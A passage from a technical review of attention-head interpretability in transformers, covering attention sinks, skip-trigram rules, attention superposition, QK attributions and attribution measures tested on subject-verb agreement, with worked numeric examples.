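If the softmax causes sinks, a head that can output zero another way should not form one. Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with sigmoid attention, in which each weight lies between 0 and 1 but the weights don't have to sum to 1. They found no sinks in models with up to a billion parameters.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the softmax and adds a gate that multiplies the head's output by factors that depend on the current token. Many of these factors are close to zero. Language models trained with this gate on 3.5 trillion tokens had no sink on the first token. Ran-Milo recommends changes of this type over penalties on the start token's weight, because a softmax model trained with such a penalty might move the sink to another position, head or layer.

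Gating can also replace one kind of sink with another, at least in vision transformers. When Fesser and colleagues trained such a model with a gate, the average number of idle sinks per image fell from 0.25 to 0, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. They then added a separate pathway for information shared by all positions and a penalty that discouraged attention from carrying it, which reduced broadcast sinks to 0.53 per image. Without the gate, the pathway and penalty reduced broadcast sinks to 0.04, but accuracy on a standard image classification test dropped from 60.2% to 54.9%.

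## Three-word patterns: when one head is not one rule

The head in the Bigram-Backcopy model only copied the character before a trigger, but a head trained on ordinary text can affect the predictions after many different words. To list these effects, Elhage and colleagues proposed describing a one-layer transformer without feed-forward layers as a collection of skip-trigrams, which are rules of the form "a … b → c". In each rule, a is an earlier token, b is the current token, and c is a possible next token that the rule makes more or less likely.

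One of the model's rules is "Israel … K → nes". If "Israel" has appeared earlier and the current token is "K", the model raises the score of "nes", as in "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. Another rule deals with a quirk of the tokenizer, which encodes "Ralph" as a single token after a space but splits it into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. At an "R", a head can attend to an earlier "Ralph" and predict "alph".

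### From the matrices to a table of rules

In a one-layer model, a head receives nothing but token embeddings, apart from information about positions. Multiplying its matrices by the embeddings therefore gives two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

$$S = W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_E, \qquad E = W_U W_O W_V W_E$$

The matrix $W_E$ contains the embeddings of all tokens, and $W_U$ is the final matrix that produces the next-token scores. The entry $S_{ba}$ is the attention score between the current token $b$ and an earlier token $a$, before the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. The entry $E_{ca}$ is what $a$ adds to the score of the next token $c$ if $a$ has an attention weight of 1. The rule "a … b → c" is strong if both entries are large. Another table, $W_U W_E$, describes the direct path from the current token to the next.

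Elhage and colleagues used a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each table has about 2.5 billion entries. They compare understanding the model to understanding a giant linear regression. The algorithm is known, but nobody can keep all of it in mind.

The tables also explain why one-layer heads promote unwanted continuations such as "keep … at mind". $S$ doesn't contain the next token and $E$ doesn't contain the current one, so a head's contribution has the form

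$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\, f_2(a,c)$$

Suppose that "keep" gets a weight of 0.6 from "in" and 0.5 from "at", and that at full weight it would add 3 to the score of "mind" and 2 to the score of "bay". The head then adds the following amounts:

| Current word | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| at | 1.5 | 1.0 |

"Mind" gains more than "bay" in both rows. Whatever numbers we choose, one row is always a multiple of the other, so the head can't favour "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at". The direct path could favour "bay" after "at", but it would do so whether or not the text contains "keep".

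### Tokens compete for attention

Elhage and colleagues claim that one can read the rules from the weights without running the model. This works for $E$, since a token with a given attention weight always makes the same contribution. But the attention weight depends on all the visible tokens, because the softmax divides by a sum over them. Elhage and colleagues mention this in a footnote but still treat the skip-trigrams as separate rules.

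A small task shows what the separate rules miss. There are only four strings, and the model has to predict the last letter from the first three:

- ACQT
- ADQF
- BCQF
- BDQT

The answer is T for the combinations AC and BD, and F for AD and BC. No single earlier letter helps predict the answer, because each one precedes T in one string and F in another.

A fixed set of skip-trigrams cannot solve this task. Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be the amounts by which the letters A, B, C and D favour T over F when the current letter is Q, and let $q$ be the contribution of Q itself. The four strings require

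$$a+c+q>0, \qquad b+d+q>0, \qquad a+d+q<0, \qquad b+c+q<0$$

Adding the first two conditions gives $a+b+c+d+2q>0$. Adding the other two gives $a+b+c+d+2q<0$, which is a contradiction.

A one-layer transformer with two heads can do this task. The table gives each letter's attention score when the current letter is Q, and the answer that letter supports if it receives the attention.

| Letter | Score in head 1 | Supports | Score in head 2 | Supports |
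|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | nothing | 10 | nothing |
| B | 10 | nothing | −10 | nothing |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
| Q | −10 | nothing | −10 | nothing |

After "ACQ", head 1 gives more than 99.9% of its weight to C and supports T, while head 2 attends to A and adds nothing. After "BCQ", head 1 attends to B and adds nothing, while head 2 attends to C and supports F.

The tables for this model contain both "C … Q → T" and "C … Q → F". The first letter determines which rule takes effect, by drawing one head's attention away from C. Someone who had all the attention scores could still calculate the softmax and predict the answer correctly, but it would be a mistake to treat one pair of table entries as a rule that holds in every text.

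Longer rules such as "A … C … Q → T" would describe this model. But for any fixed rule length, a one-layer transformer with enough heads can solve some tasks that a sum of such rules can't. The same effect could occur in ordinary text. A head might suggest words related to the nouns in a news article, but in computer code attend to programming keywords and add nothing to the prediction. Its table would list the noun rules without showing that they are inactive in code.

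### One rule in several heads

In the four-string task, the answer depends on two heads together. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic suspected that this happens more generally, with one rule spread over several heads and one head serving several rules. This idea is called attention superposition, by analogy with superposition in neurons, where a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern across several of them.

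Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* describes a preliminary toy model of this. The researchers trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens where certain skip-trigrams were unusually common. Several of these rules began with the same token, for example "0 … 1 → 4" and "0 … 2 → 5". A single head that attends to the 0 cannot implement both, because the 0 makes the same contribution whether the current token is 1 or 2. When there were more incompatible rules than heads, the models spread each rule over at least two heads. The researchers concluded that studying one head on its own could be misleading.

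They did not yet understand the algorithm. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* explains it for a simpler model with two heads, which are enough to implement many such rules without error:

| Text | Head 1 | Head 2 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 … 1 | attends to 1, supports 4 | attends to 0, adds nothing | 4 |
| 0 … 2 | attends to 2, supports 5 | attends to 0, adds nothing | 5 |
| 3 … 1 | attends to 1, supports 4 | attends to 1, opposes 4 | none preferred |

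Head 1 always predicts as if a 0 had occurred, and head 2 cancels this prediction unless it can attend to a 0. On the text "0 … 1", head 1 therefore predicts the 4. Setting the 0's contribution to zero would change nothing, but replacing the 0 with a 3 would make head 2 cancel the prediction. A reader of the attention maps would see head 2's weight on the 0 and might wrongly conclude that head 2 predicts the 4.

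Trained models divided the work less neatly, with each head taking over the prediction for some of the rules. The researchers were also no longer sure that "superposition" was the right word, since two heads could solve the task exactly through an ordinary division of labour.

### Two heads with opposite preferences

In these models, the current token varied and the earlier token stayed the same. Lauren Greenspan and Keith Wynroe reversed this in *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*. Their inputs were sequences of the numbers 0 to 11. The sequences with a pattern to learn ended in 0 and had exactly two earlier numbers from 1 to 4, and all other sequences were noise. Those two numbers determined the answer, regardless of their order. For example, the answer was 3 for a 1 and a 4, and 7 for two 3s.

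The main model had one layer, two heads and no feed-forward layer, and its queries, keys and values had five entries each. It solved the task perfectly. At the final 0, each head attended almost entirely to the number that ranked highest in a fixed order. Head 1's order was 2, 3, 4, 1. Head 2's was the reverse, so together the two heads always covered both numbers.

Their outputs also made use of the order. If head 1 attends to a 3, there can be no 2 in the sequence, because the head would have chosen it instead. The head can therefore exclude the pair {2, 3}. In idealized form, the heads support these pairs:

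| Number attended to | Pairs supported by head 1 | Pairs supported by head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1,1} | {1,1}, {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} |
| 2 | {1,2}, {2,2}, {2,3}, {2,4} | {2,2} |
| 3 | {1,3}, {3,3}, {3,4} | {2,3}, {3,3} |
| 4 | {1,4}, {4,4} | {2,4}, {3,4}, {4,4} |

In the sequence "3 … 4 0", head 1 attends to the 3 and head 2 attends to the 4, and each head supports three pairs. {3,4} is the only pair they both support, so its answer gets the highest score. The same method works for all ten pairs. Neither head alone contains the rule for {3,4}, and each contributes to the rules for many other pairs.

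However, Greenspan and Wynroe found that a single head can also solve the task if its vectors have at least four entries. Such a head can divide its attention equally between the two numbers. Suppose that, at full attention weight, each number adds 3 to the score of the pair in which it occurs twice and 2 to the score of every other pair that contains it. Equal attention halves these amounts, so for a 3 and a 4, the pair {3,4} scores 2, {3,3} and {4,4} score 1.5, and all others score 1 or less.

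One of the two researchers later accepted that interference between heads is not enough for superposition in the strict sense, and became less impressed by the result. Models whose heads had only one entry per vector still solved the task perfectly, which is harder to explain. But with fewer than three entries, the heads sometimes split their attention among several numbers, and Greenspan and Wynroe could not fully interpret those models.

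Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a model that fits the strict definition better. The researchers generated five artificial heads with random attention maps and trained a model to reproduce their combined effect with two heads. The model mixed the five heads into two in a regular geometric arrangement, much as networks arrange features in superposition over neurons. This happened only when most entries of the value-output matrices were zero. The model received the five attention maps ready-made, so the experiment doesn't show that queries and keys would learn such a mixture.

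*Gated Attention Blocks* reports a way to reverse the spreading in models trained on skip-trigrams with a shared first token. The method trains a modified attention layer with a penalty that favours sparse attention and assigns each rule to a single head.

### Signs of superposition in language models

*Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) looked for the same phenomenon in an 18-layer language model. It used features, directions in the model's vector space that ideally each represent one recognizable property, such as "a surname". An auxiliary network learned to imitate one layer of the model using 100,000 features. Each feature had its own fixed mixture of the original heads' attention maps, which determined where its information went.

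The researchers then trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. To reach the same error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and its features more often connected seemingly unrelated tokens. In a related experiment on layers 4 and 10, a joint description of the heads' value vectors needed about half as many active features as separate descriptions of the two layers.

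Jermyn and colleagues took this as significant evidence that real models spread rules over heads and even over layers. Part of the first difference could come from the restriction, because a network with more freedom usually fits better. Jermyn and colleagues considered that comparison moderate evidence for attention superposition. A worked example would be more convincing, but a year later Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, still had no confirmed example from a real language model. They wanted to find a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but becomes clear when several heads are viewed together.

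### Why a head attends where it does

The features in *Progress on Attention* take over the original attention maps, so they can't explain how those maps arise. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this with QK attributions. They write the residual stream vector at each position as a sum of features and multiply out the attention score:

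$$q_i \cdot k_j \approx \sum_{a,b} f_a(x_i)\, f_b(x_j)\; d_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_b$$

Here $f_a(x_i)$ is the strength of feature $a$ at position $i$, and $d_a$ is its direction. Each term is the amount that one feature at the current position and one at the earlier position jointly contribute to the score. The full sum also has terms for constants and for the part of the vectors that the features do not capture. The method thus extends the table $S$ from one-layer models to deep models, using features in place of tokens.

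Kamath and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. One question asked what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model answered "B", and their earlier method showed only that the information came from the "B" in the list. QK attributions showed that the relevant heads attended to that option because they responded to a "correct answer" feature there, especially when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers report that weakening this feature at option B and adding it at A or C confirmed the mechanism.

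In another case, the model was asked whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they didn't match. The researchers removed a "yellow" feature from the heads' queries and added a "red" one. The first group then attended less to "banana", the second attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", so a label such as "checks the colour of fruit" would be too narrow.

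The experiments also give some idea of how many heads contribute to the same behavior. When "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier in the text, the model completed a second "Aunt" with "Sally". Kamath and colleagues prevented this by removing one feature from the keys of roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. They suspect that heads in later layers compensate when some heads stop attending to the name. When they held the attention of all other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many interventions.

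QK attributions explain the attention scores before the softmax. A position may get a large weight because its own score is high or because the scores elsewhere are low. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at every position, including negative contributions, but have no automatic way to identify which ones determine the weights.

### Rules about absent and repeated words

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tried to include this competition in the rules themselves. They trained a separate set of output features for every attention head in GPT-2 small and looked for three kinds of rules:

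- A skip-gram rule activates a feature when a certain pair occurs. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" might support "English".
- An absence rule suppresses the feature when another word is present. "Montreal" might prevent the prediction of "English".
- A counting rule depends on how often a word occurs, either by itself or compared with another word.

For each output feature, the researchers selected earlier features that support it and current features that attend to them. They predicted that the output feature would be active whenever one of these pairs occurred. About 100 pairs were enough to describe most features well, although the descriptions were worse in higher layers. However, the test was fairly easy because it compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with random texts that did not activate it at all. It contained few texts that look as if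 they should activate the feature but don't, which would expose an overly broad rule.

One first-layer feature illustrates an absence rule. It usually activates at the "com" of a web address because the head attends to the earlier "://". The two numbers in each row are the strengths of the features' interactions, not attention weights.

| Earlier token | Attention score from "com" | Effect on the feature |
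|---|---|---|
| :// | 0.079 | 0.119 |
| twitter | 0.097 | −0.007 |

"Twitter" attracts more attention than "://" but contributes almost nothing. It suppresses the feature mainly by taking attention away from "://", just as B silences head 1 in the four-string task. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate the feature would probably label it "end of a web address" and miss that "Twitter" suppresses it.

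Such exceptions were common. The paper says in one passage that over a fourth of first-layer features have a potential distractor, and in another that over a third do. The share rises in higher layers. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched a skip-gram rule also contained the distractor. To test whether the distractor caused the weaker activation, the researchers inserted one to four copies of it at the beginning of such texts. The average activation fell further with each copy.

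They found only a few counting rules. A feature of another first-layer head tended to be more active when "games" appeared several times. As in the letter-counting models, the total weight on several tokens can carry the information, so a label based only on the largest weight would miss it.

### Labelling a head from its map

A head can also have several unrelated jobs without any superposition. Luger and colleagues used *HeadVis*, a tool for viewing attention heads on a broad sample of text, to re-examine heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had studied on specific tasks. Researchers already knew that one of these heads helps measure the width of a line by attending from one line break to an earlier one. On other texts, it also attends from the end of a long word to its beginning when the tokenizer has split the word, and it connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776".

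The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours. A single neuron can write in only one direction, but a head can write in many, so later layers can tell the behaviours apart. The earlier label was correct for the texts researchers had tested it on, but only one of the three behaviours appeared in those texts.

Even a correct label can apply to fewer cases than expected. The tokenizer splits all years from 1000 to 1999 the same way, and both the maps and the QK attributions suggested a rule for all of them. When Luger and colleagues tried every year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986.

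Another head mostly connected places, people and teams, but it tended to favour unrelated names over related ones, so labelling it as a head that links related names would have been a mistake. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities and claimed that all were in one country, although one city was foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. This happened because a country's query pointed away from the keys of its own cities, with an average cosine similarity of −0.47, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. The average for foreign cities was 0.01.

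The word this head attends to can also be unrelated to the reason for the attention, even when the attention map shows the right position. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head's attention weight from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" was 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position from the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. They still consider their account of this head incomplete, because many of its ordinary examples don't clearly fit the pattern.

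An attention map can therefore suggest a label for a head, but the label should include the kind of text on which it holds. Testing the label requires other kinds of text, inputs chosen to break the rule, and changes to words that receive little attention in one text but may receive more in another. It may also require intervening on several heads at once. *HeadVis* doesn't do all of this. Its analyses cover one pair of positions at a time, so they can't detect a rule such as "attend to A if present, otherwise to B".

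A label must also be precise enough that examples could show it to be wrong. Luger and colleagues re-examined the head that selects the correct option in multiple-choice questions and found that it also helps in classification tasks and dialogues. In each case, it seems to retrieve content that the model has marked as relevant. They suspect this is a single behaviour, but they have no description exact enough to check against every example.

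## Subject-verb agreement: attention scored against the word that decides the answer

An English verb must agree with its subject, so we know which word decides the verb's form. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", the plural "pictures" requires "do" instead of "does". "Martha" is an attractor, a noun that could lead a model to choose the wrong verb form. If a model reliably chooses the right form in such sentences, we can score an explanation by how highly it ranks the deciding word.

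### The sentences and the score

In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) took five sets of sentences from BLiMP, a collection of minimally different sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. They replaced the word that differs with a blank.

| Sentence | Right word | Wrong word | Deciding word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many teenagers were helping ___. | themselves | herself | teenagers |
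| Jeffrey has not passed ___ museums. | these | this | museums |
| Sara noticed ___ white hospitals. | these | this | hospitals |
| The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne. | do | does | pictures |
| Kristen ___ fixed this chair. | has | have | Kristen |

The sets contained 4,276 examples, half for fine-tuning (further training on this task) and half for testing. The main model was BERT, which has 12 layers of 12 heads and can use the words on both sides of the blank. It chose the right word in 96% of cases before fine-tuning and 99% afterwards. Two related models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, served as a check.

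Each explanation assigns every token a score, and the scores add up to 1. Mohebbi and colleagues measured the deciding word's share of the total and its rank among the tokens. When there is a single deciding word, the ranking measure is 1 divided by its rank, so a word ranked second gets a value of 0.5.

### Four measures on one short sentence

In the input "Their dog ___", the model must choose between "barks" and "bark", and the singular "dog" determines the answer. Suppose the model has two layers with one head each. In the first layer, the position of "their" attends to "dog" with weight 0.8 and to itself with weight 0.2, while the other positions attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the blank attends to "their" with weight 0.8 and to "dog" with weight 0.2. Raw attention in the second layer therefore ranks the wrong word first.

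Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, traces the weights back to the input by multiplying the maps of successive layers:

$$R = \hat{A}_2\,\hat{A}_1, \qquad \hat{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2}A_l + \tfrac{1}{2}I$$

Here $A_l$ is the attention map of layer $l$, averaged over its heads, and $I$ is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Adding $I$ represents the residual stream. In the order "their", "dog", blank, the blank's row in $\hat{A}_2$ is (0.4, 0.1, 0.5), and its row in the product is

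$$0.4 \times (0.6,\,0.4,\,0) + 0.1 \times (0,\,1,\,0) + 0.5 \times (0,\,0,\,1) = (0.24,\,0.26,\,0.5)$$

"Dog" now scores slightly higher than "their", because the position of "their" had already collected information from "dog".

The norm-based analysis of Kobayashi and colleagues stays within one layer and multiplies each weight by the length of the transformed value vector:

$$A_{ij}\,\lVert W_O v_j \rVert$$

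Suppose this vector in the second layer is (0.5, 0) for "their" and (0, 5) for "dog". The scores are then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for "their" and 0.2 × 5 = 1 for "dog".

Value zeroing, the method that Mohebbi and colleagues propose, sets one token's value vector to zero in every head of a layer and recomputes the layer's output. The score is the cosine distance between the original output $\tilde{x}_i$ and the new one:

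$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\left(\tilde{x}_i,\; \tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}\right)$$

If the blank's residual stream vector is (1, 0) and the feed-forward layer adds nothing, the original output is (1, 0) + (0.4, 0) + (0, 1) = (1.4, 1). Without the value of "their", the output is (1, 1), which points in almost the same direction. Without the value of "dog", the output is (1.4, 0), which is a much larger change.

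| Measure for the blank | their | dog | blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, second layer | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Rollout over both layers | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Norm-based, second layer | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Value zeroing, second layer | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0 |

The measures can disagree because they cover different parts of the computation. Rollout leaves out the values, so it gives "dog" 0.16 for the route through "their", even though the short value vector makes that route almost useless. It also always gives attention and the residual stream equal weight. The norm-based score includes the values but not the feed-forward layer. If that layer cancelled the second number in the output, "dog" would keep its norm-based score of 1, while value zeroing would give it 0.

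Value zeroing leaves the attention weights as they were, whereas deleting a word would change them, as in the example with "the cats".

### Scores by layer

Abnar and Zuidema trained a transformer with six layers and eight heads per layer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural after a beginning such as "the key to the cabinets". It was right 96% of the time. To estimate how much each word mattered, they used a test they call blank-out, which replaces one word at a time with a placeholder for unknown words and measures the drop in the probability of the right answer. They ranked the words by this drop and compared the result with the ranking from the attention of a classification token, whose final vector determines the answer. The table shows how well the two rankings match, averaged over 2,000 sentences, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

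| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much can flow from each input word. Raw attention was a good guide only in the first layer, where each position still represents its own word. In the examples Abnar and Zuidema plotted, raw attention was almost uniform above the third layer. Rollout did best at the top of the network, but its correlation varied considerably between sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.24. In one sentence that the model got right, rollout gave relatively high weights to both the subject "article" and the attractor "systems".

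In BERT, raw attention was worse than random scores at highlighting the deciding word. Norm-based scores did much better, and value zeroing gave the deciding word a higher score than the other attention-based measures did in every layer. Value zeroing also did best in RoBERTa and ELECTRA. Mohebbi and colleagues show these layer scores only as heatmaps, but they report numbers for two further tests. One was blank-out. The other measured how easily a probe could distinguish singular from plural using the blank's vector in each layer, then correlated this with the deciding word's score in that layer.

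| Measure | Probe, before fine-tuning | Probe, after | Blank-out, before fine-tuning | Blank-out, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.07 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Raw attention | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Norm-based | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Norm-based, with residual stream and normalization | 0.12 | 0.17 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| Value zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

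For the blank-out test, Mohebbi and colleagues combined the scores of all layers by rollout, so their raw attention entries for that test are results for attention rollout. Attention rollout therefore reached 0.71 in the small model but −0.10 in BERT, likely in part because BERT attends heavily to special tokens. In the sentence "The pictures of some hat ___ scaring Marcus", the attention-based methods gave the classification token most of the score, although blanking out "pictures" reduced the probability of the right verb by 0.99.

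Kobayashi and colleagues found that short value vectors partly offset such weights. The correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator token and −0.34 for the classification token, but only −0.06 for ordinary words. Rarer words also had longer vectors, with a correlation of 0.75 between length and frequency rank. The norm-based measure may therefore do better on agreement sentences for the wrong reason, since a noun such as "museums" is rarer than most of the words around it and could score well even if it did not decide the answer.

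The probe results are weaker evidence than they seem, because each correlation rests on about a dozen layers and the subject's grammatical number became steadily easier to decode with depth. Any score that rose with depth would correlate well with probe accuracy, even the layer index. The fine-tuned model provides more specific evidence, because its probe accuracy rose sharply at layers 4 and 9, where the deciding word's score also increased. The blank-out test comes closer to measuring faithfulness, and even value zeroing reached only 0.31 on it. Most words in these sentences probably have little effect on the verb, so much of the ranking may be noise.

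### When the deciding word should not come first

Mohebbi and colleagues expect an accurate model to rely overwhelmingly on the deciding word. Such a model must use that word somewhere, since nothing else in the sentence indicates the right form, but it need not do so in every layer or take the information from the word's own position.

*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) found that, in another language model, the middle layers moved information from the subject of a sentence with a relative clause to the word "that" and the verb after it. A later head could therefore get the subject's number from "that". A faithful measure for the later head's layer would then rank "that" first and score poorly on the agreement test.

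Because value zeroing keeps the weights fixed, it can also miss influence that passes through the keys. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (2023) traced gradients through BERT as it predicted verb forms. In the last layer, 76% of the subject's gradient within the attention mechanism passed through the keys. The gradient reflects only the effect of small changes, so this percentage doesn't measure how much of the subject's total influence value zeroing missed.

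Another limitation of value zeroing is that it requires many runs of the model, as *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes. Researchers still use it on smaller problems, and *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) compares it with other methods.

### Removing a head or replacing its output

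All these measures score words, whereas head ablation and activation patching test the heads themselves. Ablation removes a head's contribution and can show that the trained model depends on that head for a task, which no attention map can show. Kadem and Zheng describe a 2019 study in which Michel and colleagues removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time. Most removals made little difference, and the heads with the largest average attention weights were not necessarily the most important.

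Activation patching also tests what kind of information an output contains. A researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ only in the deciding word, such as "The dog near Ann" and "The dogs near Ann", then copies one internal vector, such as a head's output, from the plural run into the singular run. Suppose the model scores "barks" 3 points above "bark" in the singular run and 3 points below it in the plural run. If copying one head's output changes the difference from 3 to −1.5, that output accounts for 4.5 of the 6 points, or 75%. All the other words are the same, so the effect must come from the difference between "dog" and "dogs". An attention map can show that the head attends strongly to the noun, but not whether the head carries the noun's number, its meaning or nothing useful.

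*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* found with patching that the subject's number reached the last position mainly through attention in layer 13. One head in that layer encoded the number along a single direction, with negative values favouring singular verbs and positive values plural ones. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) applied patching across languages, including some whose verbs don't change with the subject, so it measured the score of one verb form instead of the difference between two.

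A head can contribute to subject-verb agreement even if its attention pattern doesn't show it. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) sorted the circuit's heads by their attention patterns. Some attended strongly from the verb position to the subject, and others to the "and" in subjects such as "Alice and Bob". But the circuit also included heads that spread their attention over all earlier words, and heads that attended mostly to the current position or uniformly, regardless of agreement. The paper presents these categories only as a first impression.

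In a small model, attention weights can correctly show which word decides the answer. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on templated sentences with up to three phrases between subject and verb. Accuracy was 99.2% to 99.4% regardless of the number of phrases. When the researchers blocked the second layer's attention from the verb to the subject, accuracy fell to chance in three of four training runs. Patching the vector just after the second attention layer completely restored the right answer, while patching the embedding did not help.

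Sharma and colleagues had found the same mechanism in models that close brackets. Blocking these models' stack-like attention lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1 point for blocking a random connection. Blocking happens before the softmax, so it also gives other tokens more weight, but this is unlikely to explain the drop because blocking random connections had so little effect.

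Newer comparisons also rank model components instead of words. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tests several such methods, mostly based on gradients or learned masks, on four sets of agreement sentences. Its own method scored highest on all four when ranking heads and feed-forward layers. The lead was slight on simple sentences and much larger when a relative clause came between the subject and verb.

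### Heads that pass three tests and fail a fourth

Even a head that matters may not do what its label claims. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four kinds of evidence:

- Necessity: removing the head damages performance on the task.
- Decodability: a probe can identify the task from the head's output.
- Reversibility: after removal, restoring the head's original output in the same prompt repairs the damage.
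- Transfer: copying the output into a prompt that asks for a different computation makes the model carry out the original one.

Patching between "dog" and "dogs" is stronger evidence than reversibility because it moves an output into another sentence. But the two sentences are almost identical, so the patch doesn't show that the output would have the same effect in other sentences.

Quirke tested versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times, with 25 prompts for each and factual questions as a control. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, he found five heads whose removal mainly damaged the intended task. A probe identified the task from the joint outputs of such sets of heads with 76% to 93% accuracy.

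The clock-time task in Qwen looked especially promising. Removing the five heads cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of about 6.5, compared with at most 1.6 on any other task. Restoring the most important head's output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired only 6%. This could mean that the head passes information about whether to add or subtract to the rest of the network.

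If the head carried a specific instruction to add, copying its output from "What time is it 3 hours after 2:00?" into "What time is it 3 hours before 2:00?" should change the answer from 11:00 to 5:00. In prompts of this kind, the patch did make the addition answer about 3.4 times as likely. But when Quirke copied the output from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target, the answer to that source prompt became about 3.8 times as likely. The head was evidently transferring general information about the source prompt, not a specific instruction to add.

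Eight of the heads and sets of heads in his main comparison passed the first three tests, with repair at the prompt's tokens. All eight failed the transfer test. In Llama, restoring one head for the digit task repaired all the damage, but transferring its output changed the log-probability of the source answer by only 0.001. Transferring the output of a head for comparisons changed it by 0.21 in the wrong direction.

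The models could still contain a transferable instruction despite these failures, because Quirke ran the full test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation task, and mostly on single heads or small sets of heads. He also checked whether his method could detect a transferable state. In Qwen, adding a vector known to represent a task raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else. In a small transformer trained on addition and subtraction, a vector overrode the stated operation in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the best random control. However, only one of three training runs produced a model suitable for this test. The results limit what necessity, decodability and reversibility can establish, but they don't show what the heads do instead.

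### Explanations trained to agree with people

Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, trained a small network called ExpNet to turn attention weights into explanations, instead of choosing a formula by hand. For each word, ExpNet takes two weights from each of the 12 heads in BERT's last layer, one from the classification token to the word and one from the word back to that token. From these it learns to predict whether people would mark the word as a reason for the label.

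The three tasks were judging film reviews, recognizing ungrammatical sentences and detecting hate speech. ExpNet trained on two and was tested on the third. People marked the hate-speech data. For the other two tasks, a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, marked the training examples and people marked the test examples. The table gives F1 scores for agreement with the human markings.

| Method | Film reviews | Grammaticality | Hate speech |
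|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Raw attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Best existing method | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet had the highest score on every task. But on grammaticality, random guessing beat all the existing methods, and ExpNet's score minus its margin of error of 0.079 is only slightly above the random score.

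These scores measure plausibility, which Mihaila considers a better standard than tests that remove words. Such tests create unnatural sentences, and a model may compensate for a missing word, but agreement with people doesn't solve these problems. If a hate-speech classifier relied on the name of an ethnic group and ignored the insult next to it, ExpNet would still score well by marking the insult.

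One of Mihaila's own results shows that explanations can agree with people without being faithful to the model. On hate speech, the explanations that agreed best with people came from a version of ExpNet that used only the weights from the words to the classification token. It scored 0.503, higher than the full version. In BERT's last layer, those weights affect only the final vectors of the words, while the classifier uses only the final vector of the classification token, so changing them could not have altered any prediction.

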